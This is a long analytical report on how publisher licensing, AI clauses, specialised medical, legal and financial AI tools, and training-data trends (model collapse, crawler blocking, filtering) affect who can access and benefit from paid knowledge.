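Some AI clauses in library licences let people read a text but restrict other uses of it. A historian with a university login can read 5,000 digitised newspaper articles one by one, but may not be allowed to have a program count how often they mention cholera. Without such a program, the historian can learn much less from the archive than the publisher could with its own software.

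### When the library answers for its readers

Libraries have usually avoided liability for a reader's misuse if they took reasonable precautions, such as requiring a login and telling people the rules. COMMUNIA's librarians say recent contracts are much stricter. One clause lets the publisher decide "at its sole discretion" whether the library has broken the AI terms, and then end the contract without a refund, block access and sue.

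Publishers can also enforce their licences without going to court. They host the journals, so they can cut off access, and a licensing manager told COMMUNIA that publishers have done this to an entire campus over one person's alleged misuse. Hansen, Xu and Samberg report in *Contractual Override* that some publishers have also demanded the retraction of published research whose authors had allegedly broken a licence. Their example, a paper on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy, dates from 2021, before the current worry about chatbots.

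FinELib, which buys access for Finland's universities, research institutes and public libraries, announced in August 2024 that it had failed to reach an agreement with the American Chemical Society, a leading publisher of chemistry journals. It blamed "fundamental differences of views on the liability issues". Both sides preferred having no deal to accepting the other's terms on liability. FinELib's statement, at least as Hansen and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention AI, so the case doesn't show that an AI clause was the reason.

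AI makes broad liability more dangerous for a library. If misuse includes asking a chatbot for a summary, almost any reader might commit it, whereas few were likely to download thousands of articles with a script.

### Paying to mine, and paying three times

Some publishers permit text mining for an extra fee. The University of California, whose libraries spend more than $60 million a year on systemwide licences, reports that vendors may charge "tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars" for it. When the library can't afford the fee, a vendor may offer similar terms directly to the research team, which may feel it has to accept. The university doesn't name the vendors or say how often this happens, and it has an interest in lower prices.

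Stephen Wyber of Knowledge Rights 21, a European programme that campaigns for libraries and researchers, takes the complaint further. Wyber (2026), in *Apply AI?*, published on 17 November, argues that rightsholders could be paid three times for the same work:

1. Readers or their libraries pay to read it.
2. AI companies pay to offer services built on it.
3. Readers or their libraries pay again to use AI on it.

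The first payment is ordinary, and scholarly publishers such as Wiley and Taylor & Francis already receive the second. The third is less established. Wyber reports that collecting societies, which license works on behalf of many rightsholders, have begun trying to sell companies licences for AI uses other than training. Swedish collecting societies also told universities not to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise other people's works. The University of California's mining fees are another version of the third payment.

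Being paid three times isn't unfair in itself. A novelist can sell the hardback, the translation and the film rights. Wyber acknowledges that charging separately for different uses is a familiar business model, as when airlines charge for a ticket and then for extras. If publishers charged more for AI use and less for reading, a small college that only wanted to read might save money. The journal price forecasts show no sign of this, though they don't separate the two uses.

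Wyber's objection is more convincing when the third payment buys nothing new and the use costs the publisher nothing. A biologist who runs a model on the university's computer to summarise an article the library has licensed takes no sales from anyone. The objection is less convincing when the biologist pastes the article into a commercial chatbot whose owner keeps the text. The second payment may not cover that use either, because the AI company may have no licence from that publisher.

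Wyber also says contracts steer researchers towards publishers' own AI tools. If a contract bans outside tools, the publisher's tool is the only lawful way to query its articles with AI. In *CARL AI Digest #6*, written for Canadian research libraries, Wheatley (2026) warns that suppliers bundle AI tools into platforms libraries can't do without. According to LibLime, most suppliers initially add the tools to existing subscriptions rather than charge separately. This makes the tools cheap to try and harder to give up later.

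A publisher's tool may well be more reliable than a general chatbot, because it can work from peer-reviewed articles alone. But a tool limited to one publisher's journals can't compare them with other publishers', which is much of what a literature review is for. Unlike a printed journal, the tool can also record what a researcher asks and in what order, which can reveal an unpublished idea.

### What publishers are afraid of

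According to the University of California, publishers mainly fear that researchers might leak licensed articles and that somebody might use AI to build a product that replaces the original. The university considers these fears reasonable but thinks existing contracts already deal with them, because the contracts forbid readers to redistribute articles or build competing products.

That reply understates how much AI changes the consequences of a leak. If a student posts an article on a public website, the publisher can have it taken down. If the text enters a company's training data, the publisher probably won't find out and couldn't remove its influence from the model. Publishers therefore have good reason to prevent this use rather than rely on a remedy afterwards. But a ban on all AI is much broader than needed to prevent this, because a model running on a university's own server doesn't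 send the text to anyone.

Elsevier came close to accepting this in its statement to Rosenberger. It said AI is valuable support for researchers as long as it runs in a self-hosted or closed environment and the content isn't used to train another company's model.

Elsevier also objected to systems trained on a mix of peer-reviewed research and less reliable sources. A reader whose answer draws on both a clinical trial and a forum post may not be able to tell which part came from which. But withholding the trial would leave the model with only the forum post, so citing sources is a better response to the problem than keeping reviewed research out of AI systems. The objection is even weaker when a student wants a summary of a single article, because no sources are mixed.

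### Which contract terms the law will enforce

Under European Union law, a contract can't take away researchers' right to mine text. Article 3 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 7 makes any contract term that contradicts this right unenforceable. According to the University of California, more than 40 countries stop contracts, in some form, from overriding copyright exceptions for research.

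The protection covers only scientific research by particular kinds of institution, so Article 3 doesn't help a journalist or a small company. Those users have only the general exception, which rightsholders can opt out of and which Article 7 doesn't protect from being overridden by contract. It is also uncertain how far a right to copy for mining covers a researcher who sends an article to an outside chatbot.

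A publisher may also avoid the protection by choosing another country's law. Suppose a Finnish university signs a contract with an American publisher under New York law. The EU's Rome I Regulation, which covers cross-border contracts, would keep mandatory EU law in force if everything else about the contract were European, but here the publisher is American. A court could still apply the mining right if it considered the right important enough to override the chosen law, but the directive doesn't explicitly give it that status. COMMUNIA wants legislators to do so.

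The University of California says that publishers in Europe do preserve these research rights, while COMMUNIA's librarians say that publishers there are demanding bans on mining. Both may be partly right, because the university is mainly describing what European law requires and the librarians are describing the contracts they are offered. Even an unenforceable ban can prevent mining, because a publisher can cut off access first and leave the library to argue about the law later, or a cautious university lawyer may tell researchers not to try.

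American law has no equivalent of Article 7. Courts have held in several cases that copying a large collection to search or analyse it is fair use, including when Google and a group of university libraries scanned millions of books. The University of California argues that training AI for text mining in research is fair use for the same reasons. The argument is strong for non-profit research, but it can fail for a commercial competitor, as the ruling against Ross Intelligence shows.

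Winning the argument about fair use may not help, however, because fair use is a defence to a claim of copyright infringement, and a publisher whose contract forbids mining can sue for breach of contract instead. Hansen and colleagues call this contractual override. It can even restrict the use of facts and old texts that copyright doesn't protect. Courts disagree about when federal copyright law overrides such contract terms, so a library that broke one would be taking a legal risk. Two of the article's three authors work for Authors Alliance, which supports wider access to research, and the third works for the University of California at Berkeley, so the article isn't independent support for the university's position.

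An American researcher can have weaker rights to use a journal the university pays for than a page on the open web. The university library has signed a contract for the journal, whereas American courts often refuse to enforce any terms of service on the web page if the visitor never agreed to them.

### The terms libraries want

The University of California has proposed contract language that would let readers use AI with licensed material, provided they do not create a competing or commercial product for others, unreasonably disrupt the publisher's service, or reproduce or redistribute the material to outsiders. The contract could also require commercially reasonable security. The university wants the subscription to include these rights at no extra charge.

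The two sides are closer on most of these points than their failed negotiations suggest. Both accept closed systems, while Elsevier objects to outside training and the university's terms would forbid redistribution. They still disagree about who pays when a reader breaks the rules and whether AI use should cost extra.

Library consortia negotiate for many libraries together, and their international coalition, ICOLC, has issued a statement on AI in licensing that supports its members' efforts to protect the rights of library users. A consortium can refuse a bad clause more easily than a single college can, but refusing can mean losing the deal, as FinELib's experience shows.

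The Association of Research Libraries (2026) amended its statement on transparency in October 2026 to address AI. The association now calls on its 125 member libraries to renew their commitment to transparency in licensing, especially when they negotiate how readers may use content with AI tools. An earlier version told libraries to decline nondisclosure agreements with publishers. Secrecy helps publishers because they can compare all their contracts, while each library sees only its own. A librarian who can show that the same publisher accepted milder AI terms elsewhere has a much stronger case for getting them too. The statement is not binding, and a library that badly needs a particular journal may still agree to keep its terms secret.

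### Who can afford to argue

A $200,000 text-mining fee would take a fifth of the collections budget of a college that spends $1 million, but it would be only a third of 1 percent of what the University of California spends on systemwide licences. The university can also afford specialists who read contracts closely. When the satellite company Planet Labs proposed to hold Berkeley responsible for everything its users did, Berkeley negotiated the clause away. Wheatley's checklist for libraries dealing with AI suppliers includes a lawyer who knows AI licensing, a governance committee and staff trained to evaluate suppliers' claims. A college with four librarians may have none of these, and will probably sign what it is sent unless a consortium negotiates for it.

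A two-year e-book licence can cost a school library $75 to $100, compared with $25 or $30 for a hard copy, according to a Connecticut school official in Publishers Weekly's *The Future of E-Books in School Libraries* (2026). The magazine also quotes a warning that the costs fall hardest on small rural libraries, which have few pupils to spread them across.

Public libraries have barely begun to debate AI. LibLime reports that 53 percent of the public library staff in Clarivate's survey said their institution had no specific plans for AI or wasn't pursuing it. For public library readers, price and waiting times matter more than text-mining rights. A reader who asks a free chatbot about a medical condition because the library's book has a two-month waiting list has effectively lost access to the book, even though the library holds it.

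Institutions in the poorest countries can sometimes get journals more cheaply than a small American college. Research4Life, a partnership between United Nations agencies and publishers, gives them free access and charges a second group of lower-income countries a reduced fee. India is too large a market for publishers to include, so its government negotiated a national subscription that began in 2025. The subscription covers about 13,000 journals for some 6,300 public institutions and costs around $700 million over three years. A university in a middle-income country with neither arrangement has to negotiate by itself, often in dollars, and a fall in its currency can raise the price of its journals by more than the publisher's annual increase.

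## Do AI assistants widen or narrow access to paid knowledge?

A patient without a university login usually can't read a review of a new treatment that a medical journal published last month. If an AI company has licensed that journal, the patient can learn the review's conclusions from the company's assistant. One licence could therefore make the findings available to millions of people who don't subscribe.

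Licensing can also create a new barrier. A publisher may license its journals for a tool that only doctors can use, or an AI company may keep its licensed sources for paying customers. In the first case, doctors can search thousands of review articles at once, while patients still can't read them.

### Who gets in, and who pays

Specialised tools in medicine, law and finance admit people on quite different terms.

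| Product | Who gets in | Who pays | What other people can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Verified clinicians and students in the US and Canada | Advertisers | At most a few searches a week |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Verified American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists | OpenAI | Ordinary ChatGPT |
| UpToDate | Subscribers, at $579 a year for an individual | Clinicians or hospitals | Free health sites |
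| AI research tools on Westlaw and Lexis | Subscribing law firms, courts and universities | The subscriber | Free court opinions, public law libraries |
| Claude connected to a financial database | Staff of firms that subscribe to both | The employer | Free company filings |

OpenEvidence, an American company, answers clinical questions from the medical literature. OpenEvidence (2025) announced an agreement with the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine that covers everything published since 1990 in that journal and four related titles. Its agreement with the JAMA Network covers the full text of 13 journals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. One of these, JAMA Network Open, is already free to read. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a review for health librarians, also list deals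 with Wiley and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) announced a deal with another large publisher in August.

These publishers also license their content to other companies. Abridge (2026), whose software works with conversations between doctors and patients, has signed with the publishers of both the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA. Competition between such tools may keep prices low for clinicians, but it doesn't by itself give patients access.

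OpenEvidence has both a medical and a commercial reason to check users' credentials. It carries advertising, and a drug company will pay more to reach a cardiologist who writes prescriptions than to reach an anonymous visitor. Its terms of May 2025 also let it sell data about what people ask, provided the data don't identify them.

### Wider access for clinicians

Clinicians have adopted the free tools very quickly. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 JAMA study of 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. A nurse practitioner whose small-town clinic never bought UpToDate can now get answers that draw on the New England Journal of Medicine. American hospitals have also been able to add OpenEvidence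 to their patient record systems for free since December, as Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*.

Access depends on location as well as profession. OpenEvidence withdrew from Britain and the European Union in April 2026, citing regulatory uncertainty, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. Its terms still excluded both in November, according to *OpenEvidence outside the US* by iatroX, which sells a rival product. A consultant in London therefore has less access to it than a medical student in Ohio. iatroX also notes that many British clinicians can use BMJ Best Practice, another checked reference, through national arrangements.

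Doctors in poorer countries may gain more, because many have access to few paid sources. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* notes that OpenEvidence has historically been unavailable across much of Africa. Landi's (2026) *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI* reports that the company is now working with Anthropic to reach physicians in low- and middle-income countries in Africa and Asia. This is still a plan, with no results yet on how many doctors it reaches.

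### What patients get instead

It isn't entirely clear whether someone without a medical credential can use OpenEvidence at all. Martyniuk and McNeil found that unverified visitors could use a limited version in a web browser, with a weekly cap on questions. UMass Chan Medical School's *OpenEvidence* also describes limited use without an account. But a Mayo Clinic librarian wrote in March 2026 that nobody could search without one (Hoy, in *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?*). The company may have changed its rules between these reports, or the rules may vary from place to place.

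The credential check can also exclude people whose job is to find evidence. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes the medical librarian Michelle Kraft, who couldn't say whether to recommend the tool because she couldn't get access to evaluate it. Patients also couldn't rely on another AI assistant to search the tool for them, because its May 2025 terms forbade searches by automated software other than an ordinary web browser.

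Access to ChatGPT for Clinicians also depends on professional credentials. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* says that users need a licence the company can verify and a National Provider Identifier, the number that the American government gives to health care providers. But much of the material the tool uses is open. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the sources include journals in PubMed, government agencies and medical societies. Anyone can search PubMed for free, though many of the articles it lists are behind paywalls. The credential therefore controls access to a tool for finding and combining evidence more than to the evidence itself.

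General assistants available to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, can now work with a person's own medical records. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar link between Claude and patients' electronic records. EMARKETER's *Anthropic debuts Claude for Healthcare as competition heats up* reports that the Claude feature was available to Americans on the paid Pro and Max plans. A patient who connects a blood test may get a more relevant answer than one who finds a journal article and can't tell whether it applies to them.

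### Are the doctors' tools any better?

The most detailed comparison suggests that general assistants answer medical questions less well than OpenEvidence, and that patients therefore lose something by being shut out of it. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The 620 questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence, and each physician judged questions in their own specialty.

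The researchers scored each system by its win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons, including ties

On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 percent and GPT-5.5 −21.1 percent. The difference is smaller than it may sound, because physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in only 38 percent of their direct comparisons. In the rest, they saw no difference or preferred Claude. GPT-5.5 may have lost partly because its answer was the shorter one in 83 percent of pairs, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

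The test favoured OpenEvidence in some ways. The company supplied the main set of questions and emailed the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. Its advantage was smaller among physicians without accounts, and its advantage on accuracy fell to 14 percent when the questions came from HealthBench, a public set. The physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, too little to check much against the original papers. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites another evaluation with the opposite result, in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools.

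Neither result shows how much the licensed journals contribute. Feng and colleagues credit OpenEvidence's advantage to engineering and customisation for doctors. A better test would be to run the same tool with and without its licensed articles and have specialists mark both sets of answers. OpenAI made a similar comparison between GPT-5.4 inside the clinicians' version of its product and GPT-5.4 alone. The clinicians' version did better on OpenAI's benchmark, according to Fierce Healthcare. That is evidence that verified doctors get better answers than the public from the same model, though OpenAI built the product and designed the test.

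### Law: free judgments, paid editors

In American law, the primary sources are largely free. Court opinions have no copyright, and anyone can read millions of them on Google Scholar or the nonprofit site CourtListener. Westlaw and Lexis charge for what their editors add, such as summaries, classification by topic, and warnings that a later court has overruled a case. Both companies now sell assistants that search this material. These assistants don't require a law licence, unlike a medical tool that requires a medical one, but a lawyer may pay hundreds of dollars a month. Larger firms negotiate their own prices.

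Casetext, the start-up behind the AI assistant CoCounsel, began as a free site and ended up inside a paid product. Lawyers used the site, launched in 2013, to annotate court opinions. Casetext began charging long before ChatGPT, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, bought it in 2023 for $650 million. CoCounsel now works with Westlaw.

Paying for an AI assistant reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools with more than 200 questions. The tools from Lexis and Westlaw gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of the questions, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database. All these systems have changed since, so the error rates are out of date, but the comparison still shows that a company can own a checked collection and sell an assistant that misreports it.

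A tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer is more likely to ask a general chatbot than to use a paid legal database. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, collects court decisions about invented citations, and a large share of them involve people representing themselves. His collection can't show how often chatbots get the law wrong, because nobody counts the people who got correct answers. A free search would have caught most of these mistakes by showing that the cited case didn't exist. Many public law libraries also let visitors use Westlaw or Lexis on site, so a tenant who can get to one may be able to check whether a real case is still good law.

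### Finance: bring your own subscription

In finance, AI assistants often do little to change who can see paid data. In July 2025, Anthropic released a version of Claude for financial firms that connects to databases such as FactSet, S&P Capital IQ and PitchBook. An analyst can ask Claude to compare the debts of twenty companies using figures from one of these databases, but the analyst's employer generally needs a subscription to that database, which it pays for separately from Claude.

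The price of the data is a much bigger barrier than the price of the assistant. A Bloomberg terminal, the best-known financial data service, costs roughly $30,000 a year, while a personal subscription to a leading chatbot costs about $240. An ordinary investor can still do a lot with just the chatbot, because American public companies must file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them for free, and a general assistant can read a 200-page filing in seconds. For public companies, assistants probably narrow the gap between professionals and amateurs. They help much less with private companies, whose accounts may appear only in a paid database, or not at all.

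AI assistants' connections to scholarly sources also combine free and paid material. EMARKETER reports that Anthropic's version of Claude for scientists connects to ClinicalTrials.gov, a free government register of medical trials. Wiley has also built a connection to its journals. The free register becomes easier to use, while the journals stay subject to Wiley's terms, much as they do when a university library buys a publisher's own AI tool.

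### Do licensed publishers appear more often?

General assistants reach far more people than any of these specialised tools, so the sources they cite have a larger effect on what the public learns. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools and published the results in early 2026. The Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, appeared in nearly 60% of ChatGPT's answers. The BBC, which had tried to block AI companies' crawlers, appeared in none of ChatGPT's answers, though Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited it.

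These results partly reverse the usual effect of a paywall, since someone who relied on ChatGPT would have missed the BBC's free reporting. A licence seems a likely reason for the Guardian's prominence, but its free access and enormous archive could also explain it. Accurate answers from a newspaper that charges its readers would be the clearest evidence that an assistant had widened access.

A licence also doesn't ensure that an assistant identifies its source correctly. In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked which article each came from. More than 60 percent of the 1,600 answers were wrong. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten extracts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI. Perplexity's free version identified all ten from National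 Geographic, which had blocked its crawler and put the articles behind a paywall. Perplexity may have found the text quoted elsewhere on the web, so this doesn't prove that it got past the block.

An AI assistant can identify the right source and still misreport it. In a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 AI answers to news questions in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Missing, misleading or wrong attributions were the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had major accuracy problems, such as outdated facts. Current models are much better, so these figures probably overstate today's error rates. But they suggest that non-subscribers who asked a chatbot about the news in 2025 often got an inaccurate or poorly sourced version of what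 subscribers could read.

### What paying for an assistant buys

Most people use free versions of AI assistants. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 5 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for it. OpenAI still gave free users GPT-5 on the day of its release in August 2025, though with tighter usage limits. If free users generally get a good model a few months after subscribers do, the gap between them will keep reappearing but may never grow large.

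A paid version isn't always more reliable. In the Tow Center's test, the paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free ones, but they gave more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions. A reader who takes a confident answer as a sign of quality could be worse off with the paid version than with the free one.

OpenAI doesn't publish subscriber numbers by income, but its subscriptions are much harder to afford in India than in the United States. A year of ChatGPT Plus at the US price of $20 a month equals about 0.3 percent of annual output per person in the United States, and would equal about 9 percent in India. OpenAI has responded with a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, which cost 399 rupees a month in India and $8 in the United States as of January 2026. A year of Go equals about 2 percent of annual output per person in India and about 0.1 percent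 in the United States. Far more Indians can afford Go than Plus, but relative to output per person, Go still costs them almost 20 times as much as it costs Americans.

Subscriptions to assistants could still spread access more widely than subscriptions to publications do. Someone who pays $8 for an assistant licensed to use ten newspapers may learn the main points of all ten, while a full-price subscription to just one of them would usually cost more than $8.

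### From getting an answer to judging it

Some researchers expect access to matter less as assistants spread. Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, starts from a hypothesis that the American sociologists Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed in 1970. They argued that when information spreads through a society, people of higher social status pick it up faster, so more information can widen the gap. Later researchers studied who had internet access and how they used it. Morisco argues that almost anyone can now get an answer from AI, and that the important difference will be who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In this view, educated people are more likely to question an answer and compare it with other sources, while less educated people tend to accept it.

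The paper presents no data, and Morisco acknowledges that concentrating on education leaves out prior knowledge and other influences. Its premise about access is also too strong, since the librarian couldn't get into OpenEvidence. But the argument depends only on enough people getting different results from similar assistants, not on everyone having equal access.

In a British trial, access to AI models did not measurably help people assess medical problems. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical scenarios and asked them to decide what was wrong and what to do. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants often left out important details or failed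 to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones might prompt users with better questions.

Evidence from the workplace, by contrast, shows AI helping those who started behind. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and the less experienced and less skilled workers improved most. The assistant also improved the English of workers outside the United States. But its suggestions were easy to judge in this job. The assistant had learned from one company's support conversations, and workers soon found out from the customer whether a suggestion had worked, while a patient who follows an AI's advice may not find out for months.

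Assistants may also treat less educated people differently. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara at MIT added short descriptions of the user to factual questions and gave them to three models from 2024. The models answered less accurately when the description suggested poor English, little formal education or a home outside the United States. This inequality comes from the answers themselves rather than from the differences between readers that Morisco describes.

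Formal education may also be the wrong thing to measure, because knowledge of the subject probably matters more. Doctors are highly educated, yet between 35 and 88 percent of their questions to OpenEvidence, depending on specialty, fall outside their own field, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about the JAMA study. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses articles to it. A dermatologist who asks about kidney drugs can read the cited trial but may not notice that it excluded patients like the one being treated.

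Readers could use a second AI model to check the first. To test this, Feng and colleagues gave three models the same pairs of answers that the physicians had judged. The models generally picked the same best system as the physicians but ranked the others quite differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and combining the three models' verdicts didn't help much. A second model may help someone who can't judge medical answers choose an assistant, but it's a poor substitute for a specialist when deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

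## Whose knowledge will future models learn from?

Much of the knowledge in today's AI assistants comes from text that people put on the open web. If careful publishers keep blocking crawlers and machine-generated text keeps spreading, later models will learn from a different collection. Blocking may keep some facts out of the training data entirely, while machine-generated text changes how often each fact appears and may teach models errors. Developers can pay for access to a blocked newspaper, but they have to find the polluted pages before they can remove them.

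### Training on a model's own output

If developers train each new model on text from the previous one, the output gets worse. Researchers call this model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguished an early stage, in which models lose rare cases, from a late stage, in which their output bears little resemblance to the original text.

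Rare cases can vanish by chance alone. Suppose a share *q* of documents mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from *M* documents written by the one before. Even if every model reproduces the proportions perfectly:

chance that no document mentions the disease = (1 − *q*)^*M*

If one document in 10,000 mentions a disease and each model learns from a sample of *M* = 10,000 documents, the chance that none of them mentions it is about 37 percent in each generation. After that the disease can't come back, because no later model sees it. A disease mentioned in one document in 100 is practically certain to survive any one generation.

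Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next copy on the replacement, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34, and later ones were 20 to 28 points worse. When they also trained each generation on a random 10 percent of the original articles, the damage was minor. This second result is more relevant to the web, where old human text remains when new machine text arrives.

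In medicine, losing rare cases could be dangerous. He, Xiang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on 216,307 radiology reports in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026). By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample of generated reports. In their experiments, the rate of false reassurance, where a report sounds confident but misses a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40 percent. In notes from an eye clinic, the number of distinct words more than tripled while terms for types of glaucoma fell by 78.5 percent, so a simple vocabulary check would have wrongly suggested that the notes were becoming more varied.

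These experiments trained each new model only on its predecessor's output. A hospital would recreate those conditions only if it discarded its old records and stopped checking new ones. In a study by He and colleagues, generating more machine text didn't help, but mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much more variety.

### What happens if the human text stays

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Errors grew with every round when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the original ones and those from earlier rounds. Part of that advantage came from having more text, but models trained on equally large sets of purely machine-written stories still got worse.

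They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If *c* is the error that one round of fitting adds, then after *n* rounds:

error if new data replace old = *c* × *n*

error if new data join old ≤ *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

After ten rounds, the first is 10*c* and the second is at most 1.55*c*. The second never exceeds 1.65*c*, however many rounds follow, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

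This holds even though the human share keeps shrinking. If each model adds as much text as people originally wrote, only a tenth of the text is human after nine models. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, rejects the claim that collapse is inevitable unless real data keep a fixed share. But a limit on the average error doesn't prevent every loss. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, models whose training data still included the original photographs stopped producing glasses and accessories. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) adds that accumulating data this way prevents collapse but doesn't make later models better.

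Real training sets mix human and machine text, and theoretical results conflict on how harmful that is. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a 2024 result called strong model collapse, in which even a small share of machine-made data leaves an error that no amount of extra data removes. Experiments on small language models are more reassuring. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), researchers trained seven generations of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on mixtures of fresh human text and machine text. The damage nearly levelled off when machine text made up 25 to 75 percent of the mixture, and kept growing only at 100 percent.

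In the largest test, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), some mixtures of human and machine text worked better than human text alone. The test covered more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With larger amounts of data, replacing a third of the ordinary web pages with rewritten ones made training 5 to 10 times faster for the same accuracy in predicting text. Textbooks that a model had composed from scratch were less useful, and a mixture containing two-thirds textbooks gave worse results than ordinary pages alone, roughly as the collapse papers predict. The comparison somewhat favored machine text, because the ordinary pages were unfiltered and rewriting also tidies pages up.

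Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used filtered pages and still found gains. Models of 1.2 billion parameters averaged 13.8 points on 12 tests after training on the best ordinary web collection. With half the text rewritten as tutorials they averaged 14.3, but with tutorials alone only 12.3. For pages rewritten as mathematical word problems the mixture hardly mattered, at 15.3 against 15.2. (That compares formats, so it doesn't show that mathematics as a subject needs less human text.)

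Neither study shows that the machine text now on the web is harmless. In both, engineers chose the source pages and wrote the instructions, whereas machine-written product reviews on the web aren't designed to teach a model anything. Kang and colleagues also tested only one round of training, and average scores are a poor measure of what a model knows about rare diseases. Still, the prediction that the growing amount of machine text on the web will make models collapse looks wrong as long as developers keep their old collections. The loss of rare material is a more plausible danger.

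### What filters miss

Developers train on only part of what crawlers collect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) traces how they moved from hand-written rules to models that score each page for quality. One system scores links before fetching them, and reached over 95 percent of the best achievable performance while crawling 21 percent of the addresses. Niklaus and colleagues used high-quality pages selected by a filter that rates educational value from 0 to 5. The filter works well on average, since models trained on pages rated 4 or 5 scored 11.8 and those trained on pages rated 0 or 1 scored 8.8. But a filter like this would probably give a low rating to a planning notice or a list of court hearings, even if it was accurate and existed nowhere else.

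Fluent nonsense can pass the filters used to clean training data. Some site owners deliberately trap crawlers in endless pages of generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced the output of one such trap, Nepenthes, into FineWeb, a public training collection. Of 36 trap pages in the two crawls that the researchers searched, one had survived the filters. The language filter gave it a 98.5 percent score for being English, though it included the claim that something "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". One page among 443 million documents does no harm. But a reader would spot its errors at once, whereas a plausible article with an invented date contains far fewer signs of error for a filter to detect.

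Stricter filters can also remove genuine writing. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to measure contamination before training, argues that developers must presume any large crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree. It adds that genuine legal, clinical and programming text is naturally repetitive. A filter that treats repetition as a sign of machine writing could therefore delete real contracts and medical notes.

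### Training without the sites that refuse

The best evidence on sites closing to AI crawlers comes from Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that disallowed AI crawlers in its robots.txt as of January 2025. This removed 8 percent of the text but barely changed the mix of topics, leaving slightly less news and science and slightly more personal blogging. They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers.

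| Score (%) | All sites | Without sites that refuse | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Winogrande (working out whom a pronoun refers to) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |

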